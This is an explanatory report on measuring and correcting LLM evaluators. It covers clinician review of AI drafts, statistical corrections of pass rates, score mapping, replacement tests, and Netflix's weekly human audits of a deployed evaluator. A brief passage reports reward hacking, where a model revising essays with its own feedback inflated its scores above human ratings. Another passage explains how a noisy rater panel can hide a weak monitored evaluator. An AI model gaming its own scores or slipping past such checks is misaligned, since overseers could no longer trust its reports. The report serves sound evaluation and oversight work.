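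The past replies raised the number of drafts for which the evaluator and the physician gave exactly the same error types, or both found none, from 33 to 50. But the evaluator reported communication problems twice as often as the physician (32 against 16) and clinical reasoning problems less often (36 against 54). An evaluator like this is weakest on clinical reasoning, where busy clinicians most need help. It also tended to miss violations of clinic procedures, many of which are unwritten.

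Evidence on whether warnings improve a clinician's review is limited. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags possible omissions in medical summaries. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, completed 75 reviews. The share of true omissions found rose from 50.4% without the tool to 79.0% with it, but the second figure includes every omission the tool flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it. With the tool, the clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3%, a rise that could be due to chance. The researchers did not record which flags the clinicians accepted or have anyone score the edited summaries.

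The evidence is stronger that clinicians can judge a specific warning well. *One note in three* (2026) examines notes that AI scribes wrote from recordings of medical visits. A panel of models first reviewed suspected errors, and physicians then checked a sample of the panel's decisions. They confirmed 32 of the 33 errors it had accepted and agreed with all 13 of its rejections. Judging a suspected error seems easier than finding one unaided. However, one of the paper's authors did most of the checking.

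The same paper cites a software vendor's study in which unaided clinicians flagged errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer flagged them in 24.4%. Either the reviewer raised many false alarms or the clinicians missed most of the errors. If the clinicians missed them, their labels would make a poor reference set, because an evaluator would be marked wrong for catching a real error. Experts who label texts for a reference set should therefore see the errors flagged by the evaluator after giving their own verdict, and reconsider the cases where the two differ.

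Clinicians can also defer to a bad tool. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes a lawmaker's account of a 2023 study in which support from a systematically biased model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. That study concerned diagnosis, not the review of text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), the number of changes experts made to scientific text depended on where they believed it came from. A label such as "no problems found" might likewise affect how closely a physician reads a draft.

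The next table estimates how that could affect the number of errors clinicians catch. It assumes that a clinician without an evaluator catches a third of errors, and that a clinician with one corrects 90% of the errors it flags. The last three columns give the share of all errors caught, depending on how many unflagged errors the clinician still notices.

| Evaluator's failure recall | Notices a third | Notices a tenth | Notices none |
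|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 58% | 54% |
| 30% | 50% | 34% | 27% |

With a recall of 60%, the evaluator helps even if clinicians stop looking for anything it hasn't flagged, but with a recall of 30%, it can leave patients worse off than having no evaluator. Both rows assume that clinicians keep taking the flags seriously, which they may not do if most are false alarms, as most of MagicSchool's were. An experiment could settle the matter by planting errors in the drafts, some that the evaluator catches and some that it misses, and showing its flags to only some of the physicians.

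### What California's review exemption can secure

California's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (California Legislature, 2024) covers AI-generated messages to patients about their health. The governor approved it in September 2024. Unless a human reviews the message, a health facility, clinic or physician's office that uses generative AI to write it must include a disclaimer saying so and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer goes at the beginning of a letter or email and stays visible throughout an online chat. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters.

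Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law does not define those words. It does not require a minimum review time, a record of the review, or a reviewer who knows the patient or the relevant specialty.

Lawmakers had apparently considered a stricter version. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) lists the exemption as a recent amendment, but also describes a disclaimer stating that AI generated the message and a human reviewed it. That passage seems to come from an earlier draft of the bill. The final law lets a clinic leave this disclaimer out.

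The exemption has some value because it gives clinics that dislike the disclaimer a reason to arrange a review, and physicians must still meet the ordinary standard of care. Patients who receive clinical advice that no professional has read should at least learn that a machine wrote it. But the law doesn't require anyone to review a message that carries the disclaimer, and it can't ensure that a review finds the errors. A physician in the simulation who read the reply about the child's stomach bug and sent it unchanged would arguably have qualified for the exemption, and the family would have received the uncorrected advice without being told that AI had written it.

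California has since considered two bills on clinicians' freedom to disagree with AI. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that the governor signed AB 1979 in 2026 but vetoed AB 2575, which dealt with protection for clinicians who override clinical decision software. As amended in July, AB 1979 required health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can exercise independent judgment when using such software. That requirement may help physicians who disagree with a draft, but not those who miss its errors.

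A health service could measure how often its own reviewers catch errors by adding drafts with known errors to their inboxes and having the software block any of these drafts they try to send. If the true catch rate were about a third, an estimate from 100 such drafts would usually be within nine percentage points of it.

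## Correcting automated scores with a small sample of expert scores

Planted errors show how well reviewers catch mistakes, but a health service may also want to know what share of all its replies are good. An evaluator can judge every reply, but its mistakes distort the estimated share, and experts can read only a few hundred replies. Several statistical methods combine both kinds of judgment. They differ in how many expert labels they need and in what they assume about how the service chose the replies for experts to read.

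### Correcting a pass rate for known error rates

Suppose an evaluator passes 90% of 10,000 texts. A comparison with expert labels shows that it passes 95% of good texts and fails 70% of bad ones, so it lets through the other 30%. Its pass rate therefore has two parts:

evaluator's pass rate = 0.95 × true pass rate + 0.30 × (1 − true pass rate)

Solving for the true pass rate gives:

true pass rate = (0.90 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 92.3%

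About 9,230 of the 10,000 texts would then be good. The evaluator would pass 8,770 of them and 230 of the 770 bad ones, or 9,000 in all. Its pass rate is too low because it wrongly fails more texts than it wrongly passes. If only half of the texts were good, the same evaluator would pass 62.5% of them, which is too high. The bias changes direction at a true pass rate of about 86%.

The evaluator also makes products look more alike than they are. If one product has a true pass rate of 95% and another has 80%, the evaluator's pass rates are 91.75% and 82%, so the 15-point gap shrinks to 9.75 points.

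Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the medical test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model evaluators.

### Why the error rates add uncertainty

If the evaluator's error rates were known exactly, the 95% margin of error around 92.3% would be only ±0.9 points. But the company estimates them from a limited number of expert labels. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected pass rate:

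variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the evaluator's pass rate on n texts, and θ is the corrected pass rate. The evaluator fails a share q₀ of m₀ bad texts and passes a share q₁ of m₁ good texts.

With 100 labelled texts of each kind, the margin grows to ±6.2 points, so the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 98.5%. About 95% of the variance comes from estimating the error rate on good texts, because any mistake in that rate applies to more than 9,000 texts. Running the evaluator on another million texts would therefore hardly narrow the margin.

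Labeling more good texts would narrow the margin. Under the rule that Lee and colleagues derive, the company should split its 200 labels into about 157 good texts and 43 bad ones, which reduces the margin to ±5.2 points.

In their simulations, intervals that ignored the evaluator's errors almost never contained the true pass rate, while intervals based on the full formula contained it about 95% of the time. In one of their examples, about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but this is a poor guide to how many labels are needed, because the corrected pass rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. On real chatbot comparisons, their average intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

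### When the correction makes matters worse

The correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.65 in the example. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Dividing by 0.65 makes any error in the numerator about 1.5 times as large, and dividing by 0.2 would make it five times as large.

A low J is especially risky when a company measures error rates on one model's texts and reuses them for another's. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with two small models that answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But both evaluators were much better at judging Qwen's answers, with a J of 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen and 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma.

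Without a correction, the evaluators wrongly scored Gemma about 12 points below the other model. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 33 points with one evaluator and 22 with the other. The confidence intervals excluded zero, which made the wrong result look reliable.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval, before relying on a correction. That would have exposed the problem in biology but would not have been enough in mathematics, where J was similar for the two models. Their true accuracy in mathematics differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. A company that changes its writing model should therefore collect new expert labels before comparing the new texts with the old ones.

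### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids error rates altogether. It starts from the evaluator's average over all texts and adds the average difference between expert and evaluator on a random sample:

estimate = evaluator's average on all texts + average of (expert score − evaluator score) on the sample

Suppose experts label a random sample of 200 of the 10,000 texts. They pass 183, and the evaluator passes 178 of the same texts. The experts alone pass nine texts, and the evaluator alone passes four. The experts' pass rate on the sample is therefore higher by (9 − 4)/200, or 2.5 percentage points. Adding this difference to the evaluator's 90% pass rate on all 10,000 texts gives an estimate of 92.5%.

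The experts' labels alone would give 91.5%. The corrected estimate is one percentage point higher because the evaluator passed 89% of the sample but 90% of all texts, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly larger share of bad texts than the full set. The same calculation works for scores from 1 to 5.

The method narrows the interval if the differences between expert and evaluator scores vary less than the expert scores themselves. For pass/fail labels, this roughly means that the evaluator and the experts must disagree on less than θ(1 − θ) of the texts, where θ is the share of good texts. If 92.3% of texts are good, the limit is 7.1%. The evaluator in the running example disagrees with experts on 6.9% of texts, so using it narrows the interval only slightly.

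A refinement called PPI++ gives the evaluator's scores a weight, λ:

estimate = expert average on the sample + λ × (evaluator's average on all texts − evaluator's average on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the evaluator's scores. The best weight in the example is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 92.0%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all these methods. The next table applies them to 200 random expert labels and 10,000 evaluator verdicts. The first column of results uses the running example. The second assumes that half of the texts are good and that the evaluator judges 90% of good texts and 90% of bad texts correctly.

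| Method | Margin when 92.3% are good | Margin when half are good |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±3.7 points | ±6.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±5.3 points | ±5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.7 points | ±4.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 points | ±4.2 points |

When most texts are good, the error-rate correction is worse than ignoring the evaluator and averaging the experts' labels. Lee and colleagues calculate when their correction beats expert labels alone. If the evaluator is equally accurate on good and bad texts, it must judge more than about 85% of each correctly, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven evaluators they checked against their condition met it on Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier test. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large random samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the error-rate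 correction, and that no method can beat a well-tuned PPI++ on pass/fail verdicts.

Lee and colleagues still prefer the error-rate correction because it can work when the labelled texts are not a random sample. Suppose the company uses an old reference set in which half of the texts are bad. The experts pass 50% of the set and the evaluator passes 62.5%, which is 12.5 points higher. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 12.5 points from 90% and give 77.5%, far below the true 92.3%. The error-rate correction would still give 92.3%, provided the evaluator makes mistakes at the same rates on both sets.

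That condition is hard to meet. MagicSchool's evaluators caught every failure in a set of deliberately obvious examples, so failure recall measured on that set would be misleadingly high for ordinary bad texts. A company that can draw a random sample of its own output should do so and use PPI++. Texts it has already escalated to experts can't serve as that sample, because they were unusually hard for the evaluator to score.

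A company can also choose texts for labelling deliberately rather than at random. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* proposes seven ways to do this when measuring how well an evaluator matches human scores. To estimate a pass rate from these texts, the company would have to give more weight to the kinds it sampled less often.

### How many expert labels an evaluator can save

PPI++ makes 200 expert labels as useful as about 300 without an evaluator in the first column of the table, and about 540 in the second. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the evaluator is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

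For pass/fail verdicts, the condition compares the share of the evaluator's verdicts that are right with the share of the model's texts that are good. Suppose 923 of 1,000 texts are good. An evaluator that passes everything is right 92.3% of the time but doesn't reduce the number of expert labels needed. Any other evaluator with the same accuracy also makes 77 mistakes, one for every bad text in the set. At best, it fails all 77 bad texts along with 77 good ones, so half the texts it fails are good.

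The saving depends on r, the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the experts':

expert labels needed with the evaluator / labels needed without it = 1 − r²

This assumes that the company can run the evaluator on as many texts as it likes. For the evaluator that flags 77 good and 77 bad texts, r² is 0.46, so it saves 46% of the labels. As the share of good texts approaches 100%, the saving in this best case approaches half but never reaches it. The evaluator in the running example is 93.1% accurate, slightly more than the condition allows, but its mistakes are less favourably distributed, so its r² is 0.33 and it saves a third of the labels. The savings in Dorner and colleagues' experiments were also smaller than the limit.

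The condition often holds when a company uses an older or cheaper model to judge its newest one. It can also hold for a strong evaluator if nearly all the texts are good, as they should be in a well-run product. It does not hold in the second column of the table, where the evaluator is right 90% of the time and only half of the texts are good. Giving the evaluator a reference answer or specific criteria could also make it more accurate than the writing model. The limit applies to estimates of an average, so an evaluator that saves few labels may still be useful for finding individual bad texts.

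An organisation can calculate how many expert labels it needs from the precision it wants. To estimate the pass rate in the running example within ±2 points, it would need about 680 expert labels if it used them alone, 465 with PPI++ and 1,700 with the error-rate correction. Halving the margin requires at least four times as many labels.

### Mapping scores to the experts' scale

The methods described so far correct an average. A publisher may also want each text's score to be on the same scale as an editor's. If an evaluator gives a 4 where editors usually give a 3, a mapping can convert its scores afterward without changing the model or prompt.

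Suppose editors and an evaluator score the same 100 texts from 1 to 5.

| Score | Texts given this score by the evaluator | Texts given this score by editors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 20 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 |

Quantile matching converts each evaluator score to the editors' score at the same percentile. The evaluator gave 20% of the texts a 3 or lower, and the editors gave 20% a 2 or lower, so a 3 becomes a 2. By the same rule, a 4 becomes a 3, and a 5 stays a 5.

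Isotonic regression replaces each evaluator score with the average score that editors gave the texts that received it. If the averages for neighbouring evaluator scores are out of order, the method merges those scores and gives them one shared average. If the editors and the evaluator rank the texts the same way, a 3 becomes 1.75, a 4 becomes 3 and a 5 becomes 4.33.

Isotonic regression keeps the editors' average of 3.15 on these texts, while quantile matching gives 3.4. The two methods differ more if the evaluator is bad. If its scores were unrelated to the editors', isotonic regression would give nearly every text the same score, which would reveal the problem. Quantile matching would still produce the same plausible spread of scores, because it compares only the two distributions, but the scores would be assigned to the wrong texts.

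In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), who work at the freelance marketplace Upwork, compared 17 methods on five sets of texts with human scores from 1 to 5. Their version of quantile matching, which updates the mapping after each new label, ranked first overall. It reduced the typical error from about 0.77 points to 0.53 and raised the share of exact matches from about 42% to 55%. Its lead is small on some measures, and a method that uses a few scored examples had a slightly lower error of 0.52. The researchers also cite another comparison in which isotonic regression best matched the distribution of human labels, so the choice between it and quantile matching is not settled.

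About 100 to 200 expert labels seem to be enough. With 200 labels, the typical error was 5–6% above the lowest each method reached with any number of labels, and with 100 it was about 9% above. More labels didn't help on BiGGen Bench, where no method worked well. Each item there has its own rubric, so a score of 4 means something different for each item and a single mapping can't fit them all.

None of this improved the order of the texts. The typical rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after mapping. Quantile matching and isotonic regression can't reorder texts, because they never place a lower-scored text above a higher-scored one. They also can't separate texts with the same score. In the example, the evaluator gave 30 texts a 5. The editors gave 20 of them a 4 and the other 10 a 5, but any mapping must give all 30 the same score.

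A finer scale can solve this only if the evaluator can distinguish between its points. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 used a 1–10 scale to score answers about meetings. Compared with human scores, its scores formed only three distinct groups: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. A mapping could assign a human equivalent to each group, but it couldn't distinguish an adequate answer from an excellent one if both scored in the top group. Distinguishing them would take a better prompt, a better model or an editor.

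A publisher that only needs a cut-off gains little from mapping raw automated scores to expert scores. If a raw score of 4 corresponds to an editor's 3, and the publisher requires at least an editor's 3, it can set the cut-off at a raw score of 4.

### Deciding whether an evaluator can replace an annotator

A company may want to stop collecting some human labels altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this decision. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts. With three editors who give pass/fail verdicts, it works as follows:

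1. Leave out the first editor.
2. For each text, count how many of the other two editors the evaluator agrees with, and how many the first editor agrees with.
3. Calculate the share of texts on which the evaluator does at least as well as the first editor, and the share on which the first editor does at least as well as the evaluator. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the evaluator's share is higher than the editor's share minus a margin, ε.
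5. Repeat this for the other editors, with a stricter standard of proof because there are several tests. The evaluator passes if it wins against at least half of the editors.

Suppose the evaluator and the first editor tie on 70 of 100 texts, the evaluator does better on 12, and the editor does better on 18. Ties count for both, so the evaluator's share is 82% and the editor's is 88%. With ε = 0.2, the evaluator needs more than 68%, and it wins because its lead of 14 points is larger than chance would explain. With ε = 0.1, it needs more than 78%, and it doesn't win because a lead of four points could easily be due to chance.

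Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A larger margin for experts makes sense because their labels cost the most, but it also makes the test most lenient where mistakes may matter most. A health service should base the margin on the harm that worse labels could cause.

The basic test also has a serious weakness when most texts are good. Suppose all three editors agree that 92 of 100 texts are good and 8 are bad, and the evaluator rates all 100 as good. It does at least as well as each editor on 92% of the texts, above the required 80%, so it wins against all three without catching any of the bad texts. The paper includes a modification for unbalanced labels. A company testing an evaluator for quality control should use that modification and also check failure recall.

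In the original experiments, which used models from 2024, at least one combination of model and prompt passed on nine of ten datasets. The results depended on the criterion. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour, but the models struggled with shape. On news summaries, most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. An organisation should therefore test each criterion separately.

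Testing many evaluators and keeping the best can make that evaluator seem more reliable than it is. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to the grading of student answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. But the researchers tried about 56 combinations per criterion, and only 42% of all combinations passed. Some may have passed by chance, so a school should retest its chosen evaluator on new answers.

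### When annotators label different texts

The original test assumes that the same annotators label all the texts. In practice, an editor may label 20 texts and then leave, or a company may not have recorded who gave which label. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) could not apply the earlier tests to 11 of their 20 datasets for this reason.

Their version needs at least three human labels per text but ignores who gave them. A program draws a random sample of the texts, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the evaluator's label and measures how much agreement changes. After many repetitions, the evaluator passes if agreement with its labels included is reliably above:

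human agreement − 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

Krippendorff's alpha is the measure of agreement here. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the panels that include the evaluator must stay above 0.56. One of the three pairs of labels in each panel is still entirely human, so the evaluator can disagree with people about 15% more often than people disagree with one another and still meet the limit.

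Alpha corrects for chance, so this test handles unbalanced labels better. In the example with eight bad texts, an evaluator that passed everything would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.47 and fail the test.

About 100 texts were often enough. With 18 models and a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. When Omar and colleagues chose the best of five prompting techniques for each combination, 95 passed. They recommend the test only if human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the human labels agree too little for an evaluator to match them.

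When a pool contains many crowdworkers and a few experts, an evaluator can pass a test that ignores who gave each label by matching the crowdworkers. On the news summaries that Narayanan studied, the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the evaluator against each group separately, which requires a record of who belongs to which group.

With three labels for each of 100 texts, the test takes 300 labels, more than the 200 used to correct the pass rate in the running example. A company that only wants to know its average quality can skip the test, because PPI++ remains valid on a random sample even if the evaluator would fail it, though PPI++ then saves few expert labels.

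## Netflix recommendation explanations: weekly human checks on a deployed evaluator

A replacement test on 100 texts measures an evaluator at one moment, but a company's texts keep changing afterward. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Olds and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that people at Netflix check every week. This evaluator, which is separate from the one that scores synopses, judges one-line explanations that tell subscribers why the app recommends a title. The explanations compare the title with something the subscriber has watched. One example describes "a funny, heartfelt holiday romance" and likens it to *My Secret Santa*.

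A language model writes hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week. Each is written for a title, and another model picks the one that best suits each subscriber. A mistake in one explanation can therefore reach a great many people.

### Who sets the standard and who applies it

Netflix's writing experts choose the criteria, write the guidelines and invent difficult examples. Trained raters then use the guidelines to pass or fail individual explanations, and write a reason for every fail. The guidelines also serve as the first version of the evaluator's rubrics, one for each criterion. Netflix keeps the exact criteria secret, but says explanations must be accurate, specific to the title and free of offensive content.

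Before launch, the reference set contained about 900 explanations. The experts wrote some with a known fault, a model wrote others that were borderline between pass and fail, and the rest came from an early version of the system that writes the explanations.

About 54% of the texts in the set fail, although failures are much rarer in production. Netflix chose this balance because a random sample would contain too few bad texts to learn from.

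The balance also makes flag precision look much better than it would be in production. An evaluator that judges 90% of both good and bad texts correctly would have a flag precision of about 91% on the reference set, but only 32% if 5% of drafts were bad.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reason

If an explanation calls a bleak prison drama "an uplifting story of friendship", a human rater might fail it for having the wrong tone, while the evaluator fails it for being too vague. A test that compares only verdicts would count this agreement as a success. But Netflix sends the evaluator's reason back to the model that wrote the explanation, which might then add details about the friendship and leave the false tone in place.

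Netflix therefore tunes each rubric on reasons as well as verdicts:

1. The evaluator judges the labelled examples with the current rubric and gives a reason for each verdict.
2. For every text that both the evaluator and the raters failed, another model compares their reasons.
3. A model that rewrites rubrics receives the wrong verdicts and the mismatched reasons, and proposes a new version.
4. The process repeats until the rubric meets its targets on a separate set of examples or the rounds run out. Netflix keeps the version with the best score.

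The score for a rubric is:

score = 3 × failure recall + pass recall + matching reasons

Pass recall is the share of human-passed texts that the evaluator also passes. The last term is the share of human-failed texts that the evaluator fails for the same reason as the rater. Three invented rubrics show how the terms interact.

| Rubric | Failure recall | Pass recall | Matching reasons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
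| A | 80% | 90% | 60% | 3.90 |
| B | 90% | 75% | 60% | 4.05 |
| C | 80% | 90% | 78% | 4.08 |

Rubric B scores higher than A because it catches more bad texts, even though it rejects many more good ones. Rubric C produces as many correct verdicts as A but scores highest overall because more of its reasons are right. Without the last term, B would score highest.

The weight of 3 reflects the difference in harm between the two kinds of mistake. Subscribers may see a bad explanation that passes, while a good one that fails is only rewritten or dropped. When bad drafts are rare in production, the trade is more lopsided than the weight suggests. If 5% of 10,000 drafts are bad, one more point of failure recall catches five more bad drafts. In the score, that gain offsets a loss of almost three points of pass recall, or about 285 good drafts wrongly failed. That is tolerable when a machine does the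 rewriting, but it would not be at MagicSchool, where flags go to analysts.

### Does tuning on reasons help?

Kong and colleagues compared this method with an otherwise identical one in which the rewriting model was given only the wrong verdicts. They tested three criteria and repeated the comparison eight times, each with a different split of the examples between tuning and testing.

The results differed across the three criteria. On one, the original rubric had little room to improve, and tuning on reasons did as well as tuning on verdicts alone. On another, tuning on reasons raised failure recall more but also lowered pass recall. The methods differed most clearly on the third, where tuning on verdicts alone produced rubrics so much worse than the original that the process effectively returned the original. Tuning on reasons improved failure recall and the match between reasons on that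 criterion without lowering pass recall.

These results support the method, but the case for it depends heavily on one criterion. The eight runs also reused the same examples, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent tests. Kong and colleagues didn't compare their method with other established ways of rewriting prompts.

The method also relies on the model that compares reasons. Raters checked 300 of its decisions and agreed with 98.6% of them. This high agreement would mean less if nearly all of the 300 pairs of reasons matched, and the paper doesn't report how many did. The evaluator and the comparing model belong to the same family, so they may share misunderstandings.

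### Generate, judge and revise

In production, the evaluator judges every draft on every required criterion. If a draft fails any of them, the writing model receives the reason and tries again, up to three times. If the last retry also fails, Netflix shows no explanation.

More than 75% of explanations eventually pass. Netflix chose the retry limit after testing four writing models on 1,000 explanations with up to 12 retries. The three stronger models achieved at least 80% of their possible improvement within three or four retries. The weakest had a pass rate below 50% even after 12 retries. Writing, judging and revising cost a few thousand dollars a week in total.

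Accurate complaints matter in a loop like this because a writing model may damage good text when it responds to a false complaint. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured this damage on 1,080 answers to instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as length and format. The answers met 84% of the requirements before revision and 70% after one revision based on complaints from an evaluator that hadn't seen the instructions. The revision fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements that the answers had met. The evaluator had wrongly complained about more than half of those 331. On a subset of 300 answers, the share of requirements met fell further with each of two more rounds of revision.

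Netflix's evaluator is better informed, since it receives facts about both the recommended title and the one used for comparison. But another result from the same experiment is relevant to Netflix's loop. Revision based on complaints from an evaluator that had seen the instructions raised the share of requirements met to 88%, while telling the model to revise without any complaints raised it to 87%. Kong and colleagues attribute the rising pass rate in Netflix's loop to the evaluator's reasons, but they report no test in which the writing model tried again without them. Netflix could run this test by withholding the reasons for a random share of rejected drafts.

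A rising pass rate doesn't prove that the explanations improved, because each retry gives the evaluator another chance to pass a bad draft. Suppose the evaluator passes 10% of bad drafts, and the writing model produces four bad ones in a row. If the evaluator's errors are independent, there is a 34% chance that it passes at least one.

Older evidence suggests that revision can widen the gap between evaluators' scores and people's. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays five times using its own feedback. Its scores rose well above those of human readers, whose scores fell in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the evaluator saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Netflix's evaluator sees only the current explanation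 and the facts about the titles, which resembles this safer arrangement. Raters label some revised explanations every week, so Netflix could check whether these are as good as the ones that passed without revision, but it hasn't published that comparison.

### The five-week trial

Netflix ran a five-week randomised trial in its mobile app, with tens of millions of people, to find out whether the explanations help subscribers. Some saw explanations that had passed the evaluator, and the others saw no explanations.

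Explanations produced statistically significant increases of 0.2% in viewing of titles that people had not watched before and 0.3% in sessions in which people found something to play. These are relative changes, so if new titles had made up 40% of viewing, their share would have risen to 40.08%. Kong and colleagues consider effects of this size meaningful for a single feature, and they add up across millions of subscribers.

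The trial shows the effect of having explanations, but not how much the evaluator contributed to it. The writing model's first drafts might have produced the same increase without any checking, or they might have done worse, in which case much of the increase would be due to the evaluator. To find out, Netflix would need a third group that saw unchecked explanations. If that seemed too risky, it could compare the tuned rubrics with the original ones, which would at least measure the benefit of tuning.

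The two measures are also poor tests of accuracy, because a misleading explanation could raise both. Netflix's study of synopses also measured abandonment, but the paper on explanations reports no such figure. It reports that no complaints about quality led to a takedown during the trial. This is weak evidence, because many subscribers would never notice a misleading sentence and few would bother to report one.

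### The weekly sample and the alert rule

Each week, Netflix selects about 300 explanations for raters to judge. The sample has fixed shares of explanations that passed immediately, passed after revision or were dropped, so that results are comparable from week to week. Including dropped explanations lets Netflix see which good texts the evaluator rejects. The sample also favours new titles, where the evaluator is most likely to encounter unfamiliar material.

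At least three raters judge each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct. Netflix then scores the evaluator and every rater against the majority on each of the three measures used in tuning. It raises an alert if:

evaluator's score < raters' mean − 2 × raters' standard deviation

Suppose three raters have failure recalls of 0.88, 0.92 and 0.96. Their mean is 0.92 and their sample standard deviation is 0.04, so the alert line is 0.92 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.84. An evaluator with a recall of 0.82 triggers an alert, but one with a recall of 0.86 does not.

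This calculation divides by one less than the number of raters, as is usual for a sample. Dividing by three instead would put the threshold at about 0.855. The paper doesn't say which version Netflix uses, and with so few raters the difference could affect whether an evaluator at 0.85 triggers an alert.

The rule applies to the whole sample and, separately, to new titles. An alert starts another round of rubric tuning that includes the newly labelled texts. A person must approve the new rubric before it goes into use, and Netflix keeps the old one in case it has to switch back.

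### How a noisy panel can hide a weak evaluator

Netflix chose not to use a fixed alert threshold. Raters disagree more in weeks with harder texts, and an evaluator shouldn't trigger an alert just because it does poorly on texts that people also find hard. But the rule makes the same allowance when raters disagree for other reasons, such as carelessness or a poor grasp of the guidelines.

| Panel | Raters' failure recalls | Mean | Standard deviation | Alert line |
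|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar raters | 0.88, 0.92, 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Widely spread raters | 0.72, 0.84, 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| One weak rater | 0.64, 0.92, 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

An evaluator with a failure recall of 0.70 misses 30 of every 100 bad explanations. This would trigger an alert with the panel of similar raters, but not with either of the other two panels. In the last row, two raters are excellent, but the third alone lowers the alert line from above 0.80 to below 0.50.

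The alert line also moves by chance, because three raters are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. If the true standard deviation were always 0.04 and the scores followed a normal distribution, the estimate would range from about 0.006 to 0.077 in 95% of weeks. With a mean of 0.92, the alert line could then be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.77, even if the raters and texts had not changed. A larger panel would make the line vary less.

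The rule puts the evaluator at a disadvantage because, as with the synopsis writers, each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. If each rater is right 90% of the time and they err independently, a rater matches the majority on 91% of texts, while an equally accurate evaluator matches it on 88%. Calderon and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out each rater in turn.

The simplest protection against a noisy panel would be a fixed minimum alongside the moving threshold, so that failure recall below 0.80, for instance, always raised an alert. Omar and colleagues also allow more tolerance when people disagree, but by default their test lets the evaluator increase disagreement by no more than a tenth.

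Netflix could also treat a wide spread as a reason to check the raters. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta does this for a system that evaluates conversations between customers and business chatbots. When an audit result is poor, Meta investigates both the evaluators and the human reviewers. It also slips texts with known answers into the reviewers' normal work, and these regular tests have led it to reassign reviewers more than 70 times.

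The separate check on new titles has a different weakness, which is its small sample. Suppose a week's sample contains 20 bad explanations of new titles, and the alert line is 0.84. An evaluator that catches only 80% of such texts on average would catch at least 17 of the 20, and so stay above the line, in 41% of weeks. Repeating the check helps, because this evaluator has only about a 3% chance of staying above the line four weeks in a row.

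### No alerts so far

Since launch, the evaluator has stayed above the alert line every week, on every measure, for both the full sample and the new titles, which is some evidence that it works well. If the evaluator behaved like one more rater from the same pool, it would fall below the line in about 11% of checks with a panel of three, or about 4% with a panel of ten. A long run without alerts would suggest that it follows the majority more closely than a typical rater does, but it could also mean that the raters' scores were widely spread and the line was low. Kong and colleagues publish neither the weekly scores nor the number of weeks, so an outsider can't tell which.

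Because there have been no alerts, Netflix has also never had to re-tune the evaluator after one. The paper acknowledges that Netflix has tested re-tuning only offline. There is also no published test of whether the alert would trigger when it should. Netflix could test this without collecting more labels by running a deliberately weakened rubric on past weekly samples and counting the weeks until an alert.

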